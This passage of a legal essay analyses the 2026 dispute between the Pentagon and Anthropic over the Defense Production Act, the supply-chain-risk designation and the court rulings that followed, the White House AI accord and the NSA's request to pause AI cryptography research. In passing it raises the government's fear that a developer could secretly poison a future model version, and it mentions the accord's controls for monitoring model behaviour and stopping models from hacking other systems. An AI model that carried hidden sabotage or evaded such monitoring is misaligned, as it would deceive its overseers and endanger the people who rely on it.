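Few companies could afford that in 2023. In September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports and estimated that it would cover at most 15 companies.

The legal basis for the reporting requirement was Title VII's power to demand information necessary or appropriate for administering the act. Critics said Biden was using a production law to regulate technology. He wasn't ordering any models or financing their production, so it was hard to see what part of the act the reports would help administer. The government can use a factory survey to learn whether industry can make enough shells, but red-team test results show whether a product is safe, which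 is normally the business of a regulator with its own statute. The reporting duty was also continuous, while surveys usually end.

Defenders of the order could point to a sentence in Title VII that expressly allows studies of whether American industry can support national defense. BIS had long used it to require companies to answer surveys. The military was likely to depend on these models, so it needed to know which ones existed, whether they worked reliably, and whether a foreign government could steal them. The order also didn't forbid anyone from training or releasing a model.

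The defense is strong for the reports on computing clusters and stolen weights. It is weaker for safety tests, because if a study of industrial capacity can cover whether a model would help with a bioweapon, it could cover almost anything. No court decided the question. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before BIS had finished its rule, and his administration said the order had burdened companies and would stifle innovation. The statute hasn't changed, so a later president could send out the same questions within weeks.

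### Hegseth's warning to Anthropic

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January 2026, Hegseth directed the department to allow "any lawful use" in all its AI contracts within 180 days. On Tuesday, February 24, he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until Friday to accept this term. According to AP, officials warned that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon could end its contract, label it a supply chain risk, or use the DPA to get broader authority over its products.

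The Pentagon's underlying position was that the law, not the supplier, should decide how the military uses what it buys. That is reasonable, because commanders can't easily plan an operation around a tool if a private company may object to how they use it, and voters can't remove Anthropic's executives. Anthropic's reply was also reasonable, because the law has few specific rules on military AI and a company normally chooses what it sells.

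The most useful legal analysis is *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published the next day. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls the threat an enormous escalation from Biden's reporting duty, which Republicans had already called overreach. Biden's use of the DPA makes it hard for Anthropic to argue that the act doesn't apply to AI at all. The dispute was about the terms on which Anthropic would serve the Pentagon. Anthropic was willing to provide the ordinary version of Claude, and nobody disputed that the Pentagon could get priority access to it.

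### Whether an unrestricted model is a new product

Hegseth might have wanted the existing Claude without the contractual restrictions. The government could argue that this would be the same product, with the same weights and abilities, on different terms. Title I lets the president require a company to accept a contract, and every contract has terms. If a supplier could refuse a rated order because of its own policy, a steel maker that disapproved of war could refuse to sell armor plate to the army, which is the kind of refusal the act was written to overcome. The allocation power supports the government's case even more, because the president can allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Rozenshtein thinks this broad wording arguably favors the government.

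Anthropic could argue that Claude is a service and its usage rules are part of that service. It offers no version without them, so the government would be demanding something new. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest court whose work Rozenshtein relies on, reports that some agencies believe they can make companies supply products the companies don't ordinarily make. Baker doubts this, because Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to grant that power.

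BIS's own rules favor Anthropic, at least at first. They let a company reject an order for a service it doesn't perform, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms. They also forbid the company to give a rated order worse terms than comparable customers get, which suggests that the government is entitled to the same terms as those customers but not better ones. The government could respond that Anthropic had already relaxed its general terms for some agencies, so they weren't really regular terms. The Commerce Department could also override the refusal, and then a court would have to decide what the statute itself allows.

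The allocation argument has a weakness that Rozenshtein doesn't discuss. BIS's rules allow allocations only when priority orders can't secure enough supply or would badly disrupt the civilian economy. The Pentagon had no shortage of Claude, and other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. BIS could change the rule, but it would be rewriting a shortage policy to win a contract dispute.

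Rozenshtein also suggests that the major questions doctrine could help Anthropic, citing the tariff ruling issued four days before the threat. This argument is weaker than it sounds because only three justices relied on the doctrine in that case, and Congress plainly meant the DPA to let presidents direct industry. A challenger would do better to argue from the ordinary meaning of "allocate" and "acceptance". Charlie Bullock, another lawyer who has studied the act's application to AI, thinks neither side has "a slam dunk". That seems right, although the government has a noticeably better case for changing contract terms than for requiring Anthropic to build something.

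If Anthropic received a formal order, its safest course would be to comply under protest and seek a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within days. The company would have standing to sue and, if an agency issued the order, could bring a claim under the Administrative Procedure Act. Unlike in the 1952 steel seizure, the government could point to a statute.

### Retraining as compelled speech

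Deleting a clause from a contract doesn't change how a model behaves. If Claude's training had made it refuse to pick targets for an autonomous weapon, it would probably still refuse. The Pentagon might then want Anthropic to retrain it. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, described the threat as an attempt to make the company redesign its product's safety architecture. Reports of the meeting don't establish that Hegseth demanded this.

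A retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government's best textual argument is that the DPA defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item, so retraining could be a service that the president may require. But Title I excludes contracts of employment, so an order requiring Anthropic to do the work couldn't require its engineers to stay.

The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that the government was seeking a power Congress had chosen not to give it. In the better-known case, a California judge ordered Apple to help unlock the phone of a gunman in San Bernardino. Apple objected that being forced to write code was compelled speech, but the FBI got into the phone another way and withdrew the case before the court ruled on that argument. The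 government relied on the All Writs Act, a short law that fills gaps in courts' powers. Its position would be stronger under the DPA, which expressly allows compulsion.

Anthropic could argue that the First Amendment protects its training choices because they express its values. It publishes a long account of how it wants Claude to behave and why, and retraining would require its staff to write examples that teach the opposite. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado couldn't make a web designer create wedding sites with messages she rejected. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it recognized that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be protected expression. Several justices were wary of extending this protection very far, though, and Justice Barrett questioned whether it would still apply if a platform's owners left those choices to an AI tool.

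The government could reply that it wants a working tool and doesn't care what Anthropic believes. Nobody reading a targeting report inside the Pentagon would take it for the company's opinion. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that withheld federal money from universities whose law schools shut out military recruiters. The Court reasoned that hosting a recruiter was conduct and didn't imply agreement with the military's policies.

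Anthropic has the stronger argument about retraining, because writing a model's values is much closer to designing the website than to lending a recruiter a room. Its speech objection to the Pentagon using an existing model would be weaker. Even if a court agreed that a retraining order compels speech, it could uphold the order if the military need were great enough and there were no less intrusive way to meet it. That last condition would be hard to show, because other developers are willing to sell without the restrictions.

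### A threat without an order

Hegseth never issued the order. By that Friday the administration had apparently dropped the idea, according to Lawfare, and it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk instead. Critics noted that the Pentagon had threatened to treat the same company as both indispensable and dangerous. The two positions can be consistent, since depending heavily on a supplier that might refuse to cooperate is a risk. But if that was the worry, buying from another company would have been simpler than compulsion.

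The government can sometimes get what it wants by threatening to use the Act, without issuing an order, as McDonnell Douglas's customers found. Baker observes that officials sometimes get their way in consultations just because the power exists. A company can't be sure how a court would rule if it resisted, and if it gives in, there is nothing for a judge to review. The threat failed in this instance, at least against Anthropic.

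Some of the act's supporters also objected to the threat. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim said Congress hadn't passed the law to give Trump and Hegseth "tools to extort American companies", and warned that misusing it would destroy the bipartisan agreement to keep it strong, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The Cato Institute also objected that punishing one developer would show the others what the government was prepared to do to them.

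### The December 11 deadline

These critics have some leverage because the act needs renewing so often. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11 in a stopgap spending bill. The Senate passed the bill 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and Trump signed it in early September. Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) reported on November 30 that another stopgap was the most likely outcome, perhaps lasting until February or March. That bill would have to mention the DPA to extend it.

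The pending five-year renewal, H.R. 7688, would also change the act. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. In June the committee's chairman, French Hill, also proposed amending the annual defense bill to extend the act to 2031 without other changes (Hill 2026, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*).

H.R. 7688 would allow Title I orders only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. That would have been a small obstacle for Hegseth, because a president can declare an emergency alone. The bill would do more about self-dealing, by barring Title III money for any company in which the president, the vice president or their spouses, children or children-in-law hold at least 20 percent of a class of shares. This limit wouldn't apply to rated orders, and a company in which the family held 19 percent could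 still receive Title III money. ECRA has no similar limit for export licenses.

If Congress missed the deadline, the president would lose the power to issue new Title I orders, but parts of the act would remain in force. The Congressional Research Service lists the liability shield among the sections that never expire. The act's text also extends the power to demand information for two years after the act ceases to be in effect, but it is unclear how this fits with the expiry clause.

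Section 18 of the Selective Service Act, an older law, would also remain. It lets a president place compulsory orders for articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces, and take over the plant of a company that refuses. It was one of the laws Truman chose not to use in 1952. It has no expiry date, but Congress wrote it for factories and mines, and it would be odd to use it to order a general-purpose model that a company runs for millions of civilian customers.

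## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the two court rulings

After dropping the idea of compelling Anthropic to serve the Pentagon, the administration tried to stop the government and its military contractors from dealing with the company at all. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026 a judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its speech. In September the D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon keep excluding Anthropic under a different law.

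### The two limits

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic let them do things its ordinary customers may not, such as offensive cyber operations. But its terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and attack it without a human decision. The Pentagon worked under those limits for about two years, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

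That fall the two sides began discussing a wider deployment, and the Pentagon asked for the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued in emails that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

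The Pentagon didn't want to depend on a supplier's permission. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports in the court record that linked the executive's questions to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Still, a commander who hears that a supplier has questioned one operation may reasonably worry that it will object to a later one.

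### The orders of February 27 and March 3

Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before Hegseth's deadline, Trump announced on social media that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though departments such as the Pentagon would get six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help with the transition.

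A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that lets it exclude a supplier as a security danger. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped a firm that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. It would also have stopped Amazon and Google, both military contractors, from renting Anthropic the computing power it relies on.

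Civilian agencies began complying that day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and State Department staff received an internal message to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

The Pentagon produced its formal justification afterwards. Michael completed a four-page risk memorandum on Monday, March 2, and on Tuesday Hegseth made the designation under two statutes. Anthropic received notice on Wednesday. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." On Thursday the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it didn't receive one of the determinations until March 19.

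### Why there were two cases

The older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates to 2010, when Congress worried that foreign suppliers could hide malicious code in military technology. It covers sensitive national security systems and defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage such a system, secretly add a harmful function to it, or "otherwise subvert" it.

The newer law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers information technology more broadly. Its definition of supply chain risk covers acts by "any person", not only an adversary. It adds extracting data to the list of acts and ends the list with "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert". The courts later decided much of the litigation based on these differences.

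Both statutes require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. The 2018 law also entitles the supplier to notice and a chance to respond before the finding, unless urgent national security needs justify acting first.

Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive power to review exclusions under the 2018 law, and a supplier has 60 days to file. The older statute has no such rule, so a company can bring an ordinary APA suit in a trial court. The older statute bars court review if the Pentagon limits disclosure of its determination, although an analysis in Lawfare argued that this bar might shield only the decision to keep information secret. The government eventually filed its whole administrative record publicly.

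On March 9 Anthropic petitioned the D.C. Circuit and sued in San Francisco. The San Francisco case was much broader because Anthropic also used it to challenge the president's order and the ban on contractors' dealings with the company.

### Judge Lin's ruling

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic and the section 3252 designation. The government appealed but didn't ask for an emergency stay. On August 27, in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Lin ruled without a trial because the important facts were undisputed, and she sided with Anthropic on nearly everything.

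Anthropic's strongest claim was First Amendment retaliation. To prove retaliation, a plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government responded in a way that would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway.

Much of the evidence came from officials' own statements. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". In his memorandum, Michael described the company as behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and gave this as one reason its risk level had risen. The government replied that Anthropic's speech was irrelevant because its refusal of the contract term would have created the same risk even if the company had stayed quiet.

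Lin rejected this defense for two main reasons. Anthropic had imposed the same limits for two years while officials praised its work and gave it a top-secret facility clearance. The government had also written in a court filing that it feared secret changes to the model regardless of its contractual rights, so Lin concluded that accepting the term wouldn't have protected Anthropic. That conclusion is debatable, because a company that accepted the term might also have seemed less likely to tamper with its product.

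The government has more freedom to react to speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. Lin found that this freedom didn't apply, since a customer can stop buying from a company but has no power to order unrelated businesses to shun it. She held that the government would lose even under the more lenient test, because it had no evidence that such broad measures were needed for national security.

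The second claim concerned due process. A supplier has no general right to a government contract, but it has a right to be considered for one on the same terms as everyone else. Officials who take away that right while damaging the supplier's reputation normally have to give the supplier notice and a chance to respond first. Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which held that the Pentagon owed the company Hesai a chance to respond before putting it on the list of "Chinese military companies", the same list that DJI challenged.

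A chance to respond could have made a difference for Anthropic. Michael warned in his memorandum that the company might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before use. In court the government stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with an installed model and argued instead that the company might secretly poison a future version.

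Lin also found that Anthropic didn't meet the definition in section 3252, which she read as covering covert acts, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The Pentagon had also broken procedural rules. In his letters to congressional committees, Hegseth asserted that no less intrusive measure was available but didn't discuss any alternatives. Pentagon regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the one in the file came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

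These failures helped persuade Lin that the designation was arbitrary and that its official reasons were a pretext. Hegseth had announced the decision as "final" before his staff wrote the memorandum supporting it. Other agencies later worked with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, which suggests they did not see the company as a potential saboteur. The government conceded that no statute authorized the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, but it never withdrew the ban, and its lawyers refused to agree to an order against it.

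Anthropic lost its ultra vires claim that the president had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin held that the company hadn't shown that Trump clearly exceeded his authority. It had mentioned several procurement statutes only in passing, and under *Dalton v. Specter*, exceeding a statute doesn't automatically violate the Constitution. Lin could still stop agencies from carrying out the order because Trump had issued it as retaliation and without due process. The same order would have been much harder to challenge if he had issued it quietly and cited cost as the reason.

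Lin directed her remedy at the agencies, much as the courts in the steel case had directed theirs at the secretary of commerce and not at Truman. She also ruled in favor of some agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. Her ruling doesn't require anyone to buy Claude, and agencies can still lawfully end their contracts.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic did worse in the D.C. Circuit. On March 11 it asked the court to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case went on. The judges refused on April 8 but agreed to hear the case quickly. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military AI purchases during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic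 Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao doubted at the May 19 hearing that they could second-guess Hegseth.

On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Katsas wrote the opinion, which Judge Rao joined. They gave the words "any person" and "manipulate" their plain meaning, so a supplier can be a supply chain risk without intending harm. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, which could "deny" the Pentagon a function it needs. Katsas accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

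The majority then found ample evidence of a risk. Claude's restrictions had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once, and the dispute over the operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The refusals are weaker evidence than they seem, because in the one episode that Lin's order examines, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

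Anthropic's inability to access models the Pentagon has already installed didn't help its case much. Katsas reasoned that the Pentagon will need new versions and that Anthropic shapes how each one behaves through training. His reasoning is fair, because an AI model soon becomes obsolete without updates. But the Pentagon can test a new version and decline to install it, so the danger is less immediate than it would be if Anthropic could shut off installed models.

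According to Bot Mutiny, the majority also held that the Pentagon did not have to examine every contractor's use of Claude before excluding it. Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of that review. The majority held that any mistake in giving notice was harmless because the Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused to reconsider on June 3. It also held that the need to act quickly justified holding this exchange after the exclusion.

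The harmless-error reasoning disadvantages suppliers, because an official who has publicly called a decision final is unlikely to reverse it three months later, whatever the supplier writes. An earlier response might also have failed, but Hegseth would have received it before committing himself.

The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more AI regulation.

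### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read the 2018 definition much more narrowly. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously introducing an unwanted function. Courts often interpret a general word at the end of a list by the specific ones before it, and Henderson concluded that this one covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. In her view Congress hadn't meant to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse describes her as arguing that Anthropic did meet the definition, but that is the opposite of her position.)

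Both sides can find support in the wording of the 2018 law. Congress replaced "adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate", and judges usually assume that such changes have a purpose. Henderson can reply that "any person" changes who may pose the risk, not what that person has to do, and that Congress hardly needed to mention sabotage if "manipulate" covers every deliberate choice about how a product works.

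The law's history seems to favor Henderson. Congress, fearing spying and sabotage, passed it soon after banning Kaspersky software and Huawei equipment from federal systems. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points, while Congress's own words show different concerns. But many judges give legislative history little weight when they think the text is clear. The disagreement doesn't follow party lines, since President George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson.

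### How both rulings can stand

The two courts' statutory rulings don't contradict each other, because they applied different definitions. Lin decided that Anthropic wasn't an adversary likely to subvert a military system, while the D.C. Circuit decided that it was a person who might manipulate a product. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, but that those conclusions didn't control its review of the 2018 law.

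The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. Lin judged a wider set of actions, including an order to civilian agencies and a ban on private business, which look more like punishment than a decision about what the Pentagon should buy. The courts also focused on different speech. Lin considered Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon during the negotiations, while the majority contrasted the refused contract term with the company's support for regulation.

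Lin held that the section 3252 designation was retaliatory, and Hegseth made both designations on the same day, relying largely on the same memorandum. The courts also disagreed on due process, where Lin found no urgency and the D.C. Circuit found sufficient urgency. Those findings are hard to reconcile. Neither court has to follow the other, so the conflict will last unless a higher court resolves it or one of the rulings is overturned on appeal.

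As a result, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and may bar contractors from using it for Pentagon work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Under Lin's ruling, agencies may not carry out the president's order, and Hegseth may not forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. An aircraft maker could therefore use Claude to design an airliner but not a fighter jet.

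In practice, contractors may not bother with that distinction. A company that uses Claude in one division and works for the Pentagon in another has to keep that work separate and be ready to prove it. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A majority of the court's active judges would have to agree, which they rarely do. The case was still open in mid-November. The court normally waits to formally close a case until it has decided such a request, but the delay doesn't help Anthropic because no court ever suspended the designation under the 2018 law. If the full court refuses, the company can ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

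In the San Francisco case, the two sides had agreed to pause the government's appeal of Lin's March injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled. WIRED, as cited by Bot Mutiny, expected years of appeals in both disputes.

### How long relief took

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after Anthropic sued |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Trump and Hegseth announce the bans | 10 days before |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in both courts | 0 |
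| March 26 | Lin temporarily blocks the president's order, the ban on contractors' dealings and the section 3252 designation | 17 |
| April 8 | The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the section 4713 designation | 30 |
| June 3 | Hegseth refuses to reconsider | 86 |
| August 27 | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims | 171 |
| September 25 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the section 4713 designation | 200 |
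| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case | 218 |

Anthropic won its first court relief 27 days after the announcements, about half the time the steel companies waited for their final victory in 1952. The speed mattered because more than a hundred business customers had contacted the company, worried about the government's actions. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A small company might not have survived four weeks of the same ban on contractors doing business with it.

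The wait for a ruling was much worse for Anthropic under the 2018 law. The 180 days for removing Claude from Pentagon systems ran out around September 1, more than three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled. Even if Anthropic had won, the Pentagon might already have replaced Claude in many systems, and no judge would have ordered it to switch back. The court had already expedited the case, so only a suspension in the spring could have prevented this.

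### Choosing a supplier and punishing one

Neither court doubted that the Pentagon may buy its AI from another company. Lin wrote that it was free to select its vendor, and Amodei had offered to help with the change. The dispute is about what the Pentagon may do beyond switching vendors.

The Pentagon has a good reason for wanting more than the power to cancel a contract, because it often gets Claude through other companies that have built the model into their products. Canceling its agreement with Anthropic wouldn't remove Claude from a contractor's planning software, and officials might not know it was there. If they seriously doubted that the model would work in a crisis, they would want it out of every supplier's products. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a lawyer who supported the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty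 created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

This argument justifies telling contractors not to use Claude on Pentagon projects, but it doesn't explain as well why the Pentagon needed a national security designation to do so. Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules appear to offer ways to deal with risky subcontractors, and that the Pentagon hadn't explained in its record why they were inadequate. The ordinary process for barring a contractor would have been slower, but it would have given Anthropic a hearing before the label harmed it.

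The designation also harms an uncooperative supplier less than it first appears to, because a company that rejects the Pentagon's terms would lose most of its direct Pentagon business anyway. The additional harm is the loss of work through other contractors and a public finding that the company endangers national security. Investors and foreign customers may take that finding more seriously than the legal definition behind it.

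Henderson was most concerned about the next supplier. She warned that any company that replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) describes the same uncertainty for contractors generally. CCIA, a trade group, had backed Anthropic in court.

The majority's reading probably covers any technology company that limits how its product works, though not a supplier that only rejects a lower price, because that supplier hasn't manipulated its product. Frontier AI companies generally train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with biological weapons, and ordinary software companies switch off features when a license runs out. The government conceded before Judge Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. The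 Pentagon could therefore probably find a supply chain risk in every leading model and choose which developer to exclude.

The law still requires the secretary to find that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would suffice, and the D.C. Circuit can review those findings. The protection this offers depends on how closely the judges examine them. A court that accepts the secretary's wish to end all dealings with a company as sufficient reason will rarely find that a milder measure was available.

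At least in the D.C. Circuit, the First Amendment gives much less protection to a company that criticizes the Pentagon and refuses its contract than to one that criticizes it and signs, because the majority's distinction lets officials cite the refusal as their reason. Hegseth and Trump made retaliation unusually easy to argue by publicly attacking Anthropic's ideology. A more careful secretary could cite only the contract term, leaving a judge in Lin's position with far less evidence of retaliation.

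## The 2026 White House accord and the request to pause cryptography research

Companies often do what the government asks even when no order requires it. In September 2026, while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court, its chief executive signed a safety accord with President Trump and the heads of five other companies. By December, Anthropic had reportedly also stopped some of its research on breaking encryption because the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, had asked it to. The government had not legally ordered either step, so a judge would have had no order to review.

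### The accord of September 29

The document's title is *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*, though it is better known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. Besides Trump, the signers were Amodei for Anthropic, Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Elon Musk for xAI. Later reports name Musk's SpaceX in place of xAI. Each company promised four layers of oversight:

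1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to check the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive the reports and see that the company acts on them.

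None of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop training a model, or lets an official order it to stop. The signers accepted, however, that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump called the deal "almost like a constitution", according to Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026). Unlike a constitution, the deal doesn't limit the government, and its promises may not bind the companies either.

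The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met a White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that each company now has until December 31 to form its internal team and hire an auditor. The companies also agreed to set minimum standards by January 31, 2027, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, which cites the White House. Board reviews are also scheduled for January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

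A company that misses these dates faces no penalty under the accord. If it falsely told customers that it had an auditor, the Federal Trade Commission could probably pursue it for deception, but it could safely admit that it hadn't hired one. The informal risks are greater, because Nvidia needs export licenses from the administration it made the promise to, and Anthropic has already been hurt by a quarrel with the administration.

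The Cato Institute called the accord in many ways a positive step that left other questions about frontier AI open, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026). One of those questions is who oversees the auditors. A professional auditor argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the accord needs rules for auditors, because careless firms can otherwise undercut careful ones. The lack of such rules is a serious weakness, since each company chooses and pays its own auditor.

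Voluntary promises can also come before compulsory rules. In 2023 seven companies agreed to test their models before release, partly with independent experts, under the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The document mentioned a coming executive order, and about three months later Biden used the Defense Production Act to demand test results. A company that signs a voluntary pledge may reasonably expect the government to require something similar later.

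### Reviews the public can't see

The accord is public, but the administration kept confidential the voluntary framework for reviewing frontier AI systems that Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 relies on. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the review process could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI. In September, a group of AI policy advocates urged Trump in their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to publish the framework.

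VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei doesn't identify the models or say what legal authority officials used. If the account is right, the government has been running something like a licensing system for AI models without a licensing law. Officials may have had good reasons in every case, but a company whose model was rejected would have no published standard to cite, and its competitors couldn't tell whether officials had treated everyone alike.

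### The request to pause

Much of the encryption that protects bank logins and private messages depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. Someone who found a fast way to solve one could read a lot of other people's traffic. In July 2026 Anthropic was still publishing work on such problems. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

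The later findings worried officials more. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected. According to VandeHei, they had not broken the encryption in use but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. The NSA also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report described by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

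Reuters, citing two unnamed sources, reported on December 6 that all three companies had paused their cryptography research. According to the story as carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Google's research had almost stopped in November, and one source said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

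The companies' own account is more guarded. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had promptly told the government, consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when", and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and didn't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

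The statement doesn't mention a pause, and it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. Including her view suggests that at least one of the two companies may not have been happy to stop.

The government has a good case for delaying publication. Security researchers routinely give a software maker time to fix a flaw before they disclose it, and replacing the internet's encryption takes years. Intelligence officials also feared that China could steal the work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the government should decide how companies do this research and who sees the results.

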